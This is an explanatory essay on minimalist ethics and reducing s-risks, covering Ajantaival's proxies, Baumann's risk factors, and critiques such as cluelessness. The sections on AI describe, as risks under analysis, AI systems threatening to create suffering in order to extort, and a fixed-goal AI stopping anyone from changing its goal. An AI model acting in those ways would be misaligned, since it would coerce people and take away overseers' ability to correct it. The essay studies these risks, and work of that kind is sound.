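For these reasons Ajantaival recommends "pragmatically absolute" nonviolence. He thinks people too easily convince themselves that they face a rare exception, so they should make nonviolence part of their character rather than weigh it case by case. In *Varieties of minimalist moral views*, Ajantaival (2023) calls the general approach multi-level consequentialism, in which people nearly always follow rules that tend to work well and calculate the consequences of single acts only in unusual, high-stakes situations. He adds that minimalists who aren't consequentialists can also appeal to a duty not to kill, or to virtues that a murderer would lack.

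### Are these reasons too convenient?

It may seem suspicious that a theory with such an alarming ideal recommends what decent people would do anyway. Knutsson, who also denies that positive wellbeing exists, finds this kind of defence unsatisfying. If killing everyone had the best outcome, a consequentialist would have to call it right, even if a person with the best habits would never do it. The best habits may differ from person to person, so it might be better for a president or dictator to be ready to break the rule. If people should ever calculate the consequences, they should when the stakes are this high. Knutsson makes the same criticism of classical utilitarians who rely on good habits.

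Ajantaival's reasons against causing human extinction depend on the circumstances. If we somehow knew that extinction would be painless, certain and permanent, and would make no difference to any other civilisation, those reasons wouldn't apply and his theory would favour it. He accepts that conclusion for the thought experiment. Someone who wants to rule out killing everyone in every possible case needs to appeal to a duty or a right as well as a theory of value.

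The practical reasons also differ in strength. The points about aliens and evolution are speculative and could turn out either way. The argument from failure and conflict is much stronger, because we don't need to know anything about the distant future to see that a violent attempt to cause extinction would do terrible harm and probably fail. This argument also isn't especially convenient for minimalists, since we should expect a theory that gives most weight to the worst outcomes to oppose acts that make them more likely. However, it only gives minimalists a reason not to cause extinction, and they may still doubt that they should put much effort into preventing it.

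### Buying more tickets or better ones

To explain that doubt, Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, compares merely preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery whose possible outcomes include s-risks. In this analogy, which comes from a video by Rational Animations, reducing s-risks improves the tickets we already have.

An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If it survives, there is a 1% chance of 1,000,000 units of suffering and a 99% chance of 10 units. Suppose also, for now, that extinction leads to no further suffering. The expected suffering if humanity survives is then 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 10, or about 10,010 units.

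Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds about 100 expected units of suffering (0.01 × 10,010). Cutting the share of terrible futures from 1% to 0.9%, with survival held at 80%, removes about 800 (0.8 × 0.001 × 999,990). A measure that did both would remove about 710. A minimalist would therefore welcome the combined measure, even though the increase in survival alone would make things slightly worse.

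The first result reverses, so that raising the chance of survival lowers expected suffering, if extinction would lead on average to more than 10,010 units of suffering that our survival would have prevented. That suffering could occur among wild animals, in a later civilisation on Earth or among aliens. Improving the tickets is the safer choice for a minimalist who is unsure about aliens, because the 800 units stay the same whatever happens after an extinction.

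Extinction-focused longtermists would object that the example leaves out happiness. If the average surviving future also held 200,000 units of happiness, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth about 1,900 units by simple addition, more than twice as much as the cut in terrible futures. In this example, raising the chance of survival is worth more once average happiness exceeds about 90,000 units. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* similarly acknowledges that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, which limits how much people who expect a very good future should value reducing them.

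*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) cites longer lives, fewer child deaths from infectious disease and a widening circle of moral concern as grounds for expecting a good future, but questions whether these trends tell us much about the next million years. If good and bad futures were equally likely, the future's expected value would be zero, and the value of preventing extinction would be roughly that of saving the people it would kill. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* also treats the value of humanity's future as an open question. Some philosophers hold that humanity has a value of its own beyond the welfare of future people, though James Fanciullo argues against this.

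On most views, the deaths of everyone alive would matter regardless of how the future would have gone. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, would treat involuntary extinction roughly like any other mass death. On his view, ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die, and he doesn't count the end of the species as a separate loss.

Knutsson is more critical of efforts to secure a vast happy future. He thinks it is especially hard to justify exposing people to extreme suffering without their consent when the benefits go to others and relieve nothing bad. A driver may be justified in speeding, and so putting pedestrians at slightly greater risk, to get a badly injured person to hospital, but not to heighten someone's pleasure. Knutsson thinks settling space to create happy beings is more like speeding for pleasure, because the victims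 of a bad future would be different people from those who would have flourished in a good one. He concludes that measures against extinction should generally also reduce the risk of large-scale severe suffering, or at least not increase it.

His principle may rule out too much. Most people who have children also expose later descendants to risks that those descendants cannot accept in advance, and few of us think this is wrong. Even so, extinction-focused longtermists could adopt much of his advice without accepting the principle. Preventing great-power wars, improving political institutions and taking some AI safety measures would make both extinction and s-risks less likely.

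Minimalists and extinction-focused longtermists would still disagree about measures that only make survival more likely. An extinction-focused longtermist might consider a shelter that allowed a few thousand people to live through a catastrophe and rebuild one of the best investments available. To a minimalist, the shelter mostly makes a long future more likely without making that future less likely to contain severe suffering. Compromise gives the minimalist a reason not to obstruct the shelter, but little reason to help pay for it unless its backers support work on s-risks in return.

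## Reducing s-risks in practice, including those from advanced AI

Ajantaival thinks minimalists would probably do the most good by reducing s-risks. In his essay on cessation for the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), he gives four reasons: s-risks are not extremely unlikely, they involve more suffering in expectation than exists today, few people work on them, and reducing them seems feasible. He takes all four from a 2017 introduction by Tobias Baumann, who later co-founded CRS.

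### Do the four claims hold up?

The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that the probability of an s-risk isn't negligible because one could come about in many ways. Its *Non-Negligible* points out that even if digital minds turned out to be impossible, industrial animal farming could still spread on a vast scale. If there were ten independent routes to an s-risk, each with a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 1%. But if all ten depended on the same cause, they would happen together or not at all, and the chance would stay at 0.1%. The routes are presumably partly dependent, because a breakdown of cooperation would make several of them more likely at once.

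The causes are also familiar. Tyrants have inflicted mass suffering deliberately, farms cause it as a side effect, and disease and predation cause it without human involvement. Baumann's introduction, now on the Center for Reducing Suffering's website, adds that advanced technology could make a war or a malevolent dictator far more harmful, though it could also help end suffering.

However, few people want to create suffering, and most have reasons to avoid it. In its 2022 profile *S-risks*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes the same about the worst s-risks.

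How damaging this concession is depends on what counts as an s-risk. A huge and mostly happy civilisation could contain more suffering than all of Earth's history if a small fraction of its members were miserable. That future might be quite likely, and many people would still prefer it to extinction. A minimalist doesn't think the happiness of the majority can compensate for the suffering of the rest, so the concession weakens Ajantaival's case less than it would weaken a case aimed at extinction-focused longtermists.

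The claim about expected suffering follows from the scale of s-risks. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a future with a million times as much suffering as today, that chance alone contributes 100 times today's suffering in expectation. Critics may suspect a "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for $100 and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest seems to justify paying. CRS accepts that we may ignore extremely small probabilities, but argues that the chance of an s-risk is not that small. It gives no figure for that chance, although the argument from scale depends on it.

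In 2022, 80,000 Hours counted fewer than 50 people worldwide working on s-risks. The problem may be less neglected than this count suggests, because many more people work on issues such as political polarisation, and their work may reduce s-risks even though that isn't its aim.

Feasibility is the hardest of the four claims to support. When Baumann answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after CRS began, someone asked for the most likely reason that s-risks might not be worth working on. He said they may be too unlikely, or too far in the future for us to affect. He didn't believe either, but said he might eventually change his mind. In CRS's favour, preventing the worst futures may only require avoiding a few failures, whereas a very good future may need many things to go right.

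None of this requires minimalism. Baumann said that a high but finite "trade ratio" between suffering and happiness can be enough to make s-risks a priority. He cited David Althaus's distinction between the N-ratio, the weight a person gives to suffering relative to happiness, and the E-ratio, the amount of happiness they expect for each unit of suffering. If someone expects 100 units of happiness per unit of suffering, the happiness still dominates when they weight suffering ten times as heavily, but the suffering dominates when they weight it a thousand times as heavily.

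Whether someone prioritizes s-risks still depends heavily on their values. Baumann guessed that someone with his factual beliefs and William MacAskill's values would probably not make s-risks a top priority. CRS's case can therefore persuade people who believe in independent goods, but mostly those who already give suffering much more weight.

### How s-risks could happen

Baumann sorts s-risks by whether anyone intends the suffering. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of pursuing another goal. Anthony DiGiovanni's guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a civilisation that forces vast numbers of digital minds to do its computing. A civilisation might also simulate evolution in such detail that the simulated animals suffer, or seed other planets with wildlife and leave the animals to starve or be eaten.

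An agential s-risk is one that someone causes on purpose, out of cruelty, for revenge or to coerce others. A natural s-risk happens without anyone's involvement, for example if animals on many other planets already suffer as wild animals do here. Settling space could help us relieve natural suffering, but would also give us more opportunities to cause the other types. DiGiovanni therefore thinks it is safer to make future civilisations more willing to help if they settle space anyway than to promote space settlement.

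A risk factor is a condition that makes many s-risks more likely or more severe, much as a poor diet raises the risk of several diseases. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann discusses four: advanced technology, little effort to prevent suffering, inadequate security and political polarisation. He guesses that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with one. With less polarisation, for instance, a fair political compromise might protect vulnerable beings even if only a minority cared about them.

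In a simple model where each factor doubles the expected suffering, one factor raises it from 1 unit to 2, and all four raise it to 16. Removing one factor prevents 8 units when all four are present, but only 1 unit when it is the only factor.

Ajantaival concludes that we should keep many risk factors at fairly safe levels rather than trying to eliminate any single one. He draws on Magnus Vinding, who recommends keeping a safe distance from worst-case outcomes even when we can't tell exactly where the danger lies. The advice makes sense if each factor becomes harder to reduce the further we reduce it. If one factor were both essential to most s-risks and easy to remove, it would be better to concentrate on that one.

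### Why Ajantaival recommends proxies

It's hard to measure whether a law or a campaign will reduce suffering in a million years, so in his 2025 essay Ajantaival recommends proxies, more tangible aims that tend to reduce s-risks. A proxy can be negative, such as less sadism among powerful people, but he prefers to restate it as something to build, such as better protection against sadistic leaders. He wants these aims to be "positive" in three ways.

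Practical goals for reducing s-risks should be motivating. Most of us prefer concrete tasks that we can finish, and we like to see what we have achieved. S-risk reduction is abstract and endless, and even complete success might have no visible result. Teaching people about a neglected problem or designing a safeguard is easier to care about from day to day. Ajantaival admits that people differ in what motivates them, and he doesn't test whether his approach keeps anyone working for longer.

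Efforts to reduce s-risks should also help people coordinate. If this work seems to take money from other causes, supporters of those causes will resist it. People can make progress on a shared aim, such as preventing conflicts from escalating, without all agreeing about s-risks.

Finally, the proxies should be measurable, so that people can tell whether they are making progress. Ajantaival warns against optimising a proxy so much that it stops serving the original goal. But he doesn't provide a measure for any of his proxies, and some, such as society's willingness to compromise, would be hard to measure well.

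The table lists his five general proxies alongside the closest areas in Baumann's *How can we reduce s-risks?* (2021), an overview of priorities on CRS's website.

| Ajantaival's proxy | What the work involves | Closest area in Baumann's overview |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and capacity building | Expand the group of people who work on s-risks, keep it healthy, and add to its knowledge and resources | Capacity building |
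| Concern for suffering | Persuade people and institutions to give more priority to preventing it | Wider moral concern and suffering-focused ethics |
| Cooperation | Make dialogue and compromise between groups easier | Better political systems and research on bargaining |
| Worst-case AI safety | Make AI systems less likely to cause extreme harm, especially in conflicts | Worst-case AI safety |
| Safeguards against malevolence | Limit the harm that sadistic, psychopathic or vengeful people can do | Reducing risks from malevolent actors |

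Baumann and Vinding founded CRS in 2020 to work out how best to reduce severe suffering among all sentient beings. According to Sentientism, which interviewed Baumann for its podcast, he has degrees in mathematics and computer science and has also studied how artificial learners can cooperate. His overview goes beyond Ajantaival's list to include legal research on keeping bans on extortion enforceable in very different circumstances, and a coherent framework for governing space, which he describes as currently "a free-for-all".

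The match is close because most of the list is borrowed. Ajantaival takes the descriptions of the first three proxies from a 2022 post by Vinding, and refers readers to Baumann and Althaus for malevolence. His own contribution is mainly the account of what makes a proxy useful, particularly the part about motivation. He adds a long list of personal proxies, including sleep, compassion, self-scrutiny and a less obsessive attitude to one's own impact. Much of that list draws on Vinding's book *Compassionate Purpose*, which was then forthcoming.

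### What this shares with other causes

Several risk factors also matter to people who want to prevent extinction or reduce suffering now. Escalating conflict could kill everyone or lead to a lasting, cruel regime. Indifference to animals supports factory farming today and could make a future civilisation indifferent to digital minds. The aims Ajantaival presents as common ground therefore include wider moral concern, cooperative norms for new technologies, better institutions and fewer incentives to ignore harm.

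This overlap makes allies easier to find, but it weakens the argument that the work is neglected. If thousands of people already work to reduce polarisation, one more person motivated by s-risks may add little. Research on how an AI system should respond to threats has fewer natural supporters, so an extra researcher may achieve more. But Ajantaival says that people should choose according to their skills, and that common-ground aims are most attractive to those who are unsure which problem matters most.

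Shared aims can also backfire. More concern for animals or digital minds should make people less willing to mistreat them, but it could also lead people to see such lives as valuable and create more of them, possibly including miserable ones. Baumann suggests also promoting suffering-focused ethics to counter this danger, and avoiding campaigns controversial enough to provoke a lasting backlash.

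### From malevolent leaders to safeguards

The work on malevolent leaders is an example of how studying a risk factor can lead to practical measures. Althaus and Baumann use "malevolence" for four personality traits that tend to occur together, known as the Dark Tetrad: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and sadism. DiGiovanni infers that people who want to cause suffering may also be unusually manipulative and eager for power. The correlation makes this plausible, but it doesn't measure how often such people become leaders.

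Polarisation can help malevolent people gain power, because voters who fear the other side may tolerate a cruel leader on their own side. Once in power, a malevolent leader can block attempts to prevent suffering, and advanced technology could make the regime harder to remove. Past totalitarian regimes were local and temporary, but Baumann thinks a stable global dictatorship may become possible. If it also settled space, its victims would no longer be limited to Earth.

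A safeguard could work at any of these stages. Baumann suggests reducing polarisation through measures such as voting reform, public service broadcasting and citizens' assemblies. Stronger democratic institutions make it harder for one person to take full control. AI companies can protect their systems from theft and set up internal checks so that no executive controls a powerful system alone. Baumann would also like to spread future technology widely enough that no single actor could cause an s-risk, but he admits it is hard to see how to do this.

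Keeping sadists out of power looks like one of the better proxies. Almost everyone has reason to support it, and it would be worthwhile even if s-risks were unlikely. It does little about incidental s-risks, however, since a society can run factory farms without any sadists in charge.

### How AI could cause s-risks

Ajantaival writes little about AI directly. He lists "worst-case AI safety" among his five proxies, describes it in two sentences, and refers readers to a chapter in Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* and to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which focuses on s-risks from AI.

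Conflict between AI systems is one of the center's main concerns. If two powerful systems cannot agree on how to divide resources, one might threaten to create suffering that the other wants to prevent, then carry out the threat to show it was serious. This could happen even if neither system values suffering. Both would be worse off afterwards, but wars between people also happen even though they harm both sides, for example because each misjudges how far the other will go.

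A surrogate goal could make such threats less harmful. Developers could train an AI system that protects people to care just as much about preventing the production of a certain worthless object. An extorter could then threaten to make the object instead of threatening to hurt people, and nobody would suffer if the threat were carried out. The difficulty is making the system care enough about the object for the threat to work, without giving others more reason to make threats.

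Researchers also study how AI systems could bargain when each has a different but reasonable idea of fairness. Others look for ways to delegate decisions to AI systems so that every party ends up better off than under the default. DiGiovanni's examples come largely from game theory, and it isn't clear how well they would apply to the systems that companies deploy.

AI could also lock in bad values. A system with a fixed goal has reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because a changed system would no longer pursue it. If such a system gained lasting control and was indifferent to suffering, later generations might be unable to correct the mistake. People could also misuse AI to lock in bad values, for instance by using it to enforce a dictator's brutal punishments indefinitely.

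Digital minds could also be victims. Philosophers disagree about whether software can suffer, but if it can, people could copy a suffering mind as easily as any other program. A company or government that didn't believe in digital suffering might run billions of such minds without meaning any harm.

### Why alignment may not be enough

AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what the people in charge of them intend, could prevent some s-risks. A misaligned system might start destructive conflicts, or run computations that involve suffering because they help it reach its goal.

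Alignment is not enough to prevent s-risks, because people may intend harmful things. An AI system that did what a sadistic dictator wanted would be aligned with its user's intent. Even a well-meaning user might ask one to fill other planets with wildlife and overlook how badly many wild animals fare.

A near miss could be worse than an ordinary failure. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, but a system trained to reduce suffering has to represent it, and a small error might make the system increase it instead. A similar error occurred at OpenAI in 2019, when a bug caused a language model to maximise the outputs that people had rated poorly. The consequences were minor, and people could see what had gone wrong. The incident shows that the mistake is possible, but not how likely a powerful system would be to make it without anyone noticing.

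Alignment may not be necessary to reduce s-risks either. Developers who failed to give a system the right goals might still make it less spiteful or less inclined to carry out threats. The result could be very bad for humanity without involving astronomical suffering. DiGiovanni therefore doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks, and considers research on cooperation between AI systems a safer choice.

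How soon powerful AI arrives affects which of Ajantaival's proxies look most useful. Changing a society's values or political institutions usually takes decades. If powerful AI arrives sooner than that, worst-case AI safety and security at AI companies deserve more effort than their place in Ajantaival's list suggests. Work on values and institutions would still matter if powerful AI didn't immediately lock in the future.

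### Can anyone know what will help?

All of this assumes that we can tell which actions reduce s-risks, and according to the cluelessness objection, we can't. An action today has countless later effects, some of which could be far larger than the one we intended. A campaign for animal welfare might make a future civilisation kinder, or it might provoke a backlash that makes the civilisation's values worse. If we have no idea which is more likely, the huge stakes give us no reason to prefer campaigning to doing nothing.

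Ajantaival summarises two replies. Vinding argues that we can be very uncertain about outcomes without being equally uncertain about strategies. A chess player can't predict the final position of a game but still knows that protecting the king usually helps. Similarly, we may have good reason to favour cooperation and to keep sadists out of power without knowing what the future will look like.

A weakness of the analogy is that chess players learn good strategies from millions of finished games, whereas nobody has seen how an attempt to reduce s-risks turned out. We do have evidence that cruel dictators and escalating wars cause suffering over years and decades. Vinding's reply depends on that pattern continuing over a far longer timescale and in a world with very different technology.

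DiGiovanni replies, drawing on Greaves and MacAskill's idea of persistent states, that we only need to predict how our actions affect the chance of soon entering a persistent state prone to s-risks. For example, someone working on security at an AI company has to judge whether their work will stop a would-be dictator from stealing a system in the next few years, but doesn't have to forecast the next million years. They still have to know which persistent states are worse, though, and DiGiovanni acknowledges that this may be very hard to judge.

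Ajantaival also suggests leaving our successors better able to act, since they will know more about the dangers they face. Baumann similarly thinks capacity building may be the most important thing to do now. Capacity building works only if the successors have time to use what they inherit and still care about preventing suffering. Ajantaival adds that acting too early could increase s-risks, so he recommends more research into which proxies are most promising.
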